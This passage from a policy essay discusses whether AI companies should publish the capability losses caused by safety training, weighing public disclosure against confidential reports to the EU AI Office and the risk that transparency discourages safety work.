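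Some results, such as a map of the components behind a model's refusals, could help attackers. The EU already addresses this by having companies send the AI Office their full Model Reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, while letting them remove sensitive details from the public summaries.

The hardest objection to answer is that publishing the losses from safety training might discourage companies from doing it. If company A reports a five-point loss from safety training after compression, and company B, which did very little, reports none, customers might prefer B, and A might cut back on safety training. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring both companies to publish how often their compressed models give harmful answers. That would expose B's weakness, though a customer who cared only about performance might still choose B.

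It would be better to publish stress results only for finished models and give the regulator the comparison with the helpful-only version in confidence. Customers would see how well each product works under stress, which is what they need to know, without a separate figure that makes safety training look like a defect. But outside researchers couldn't learn which training methods reduce robustness the least. A regulator could publish anonymous results for each method, but with so few companies, competitors might guess which company each result came from.

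Secrecy can also discourage safety training. Customers who believe safer models are weaker have little evidence to change their minds, and a company whose training causes no hidden loss can't prove it without publishing the comparison. Companies should therefore be free to publish their own results, provided they publish all of them.
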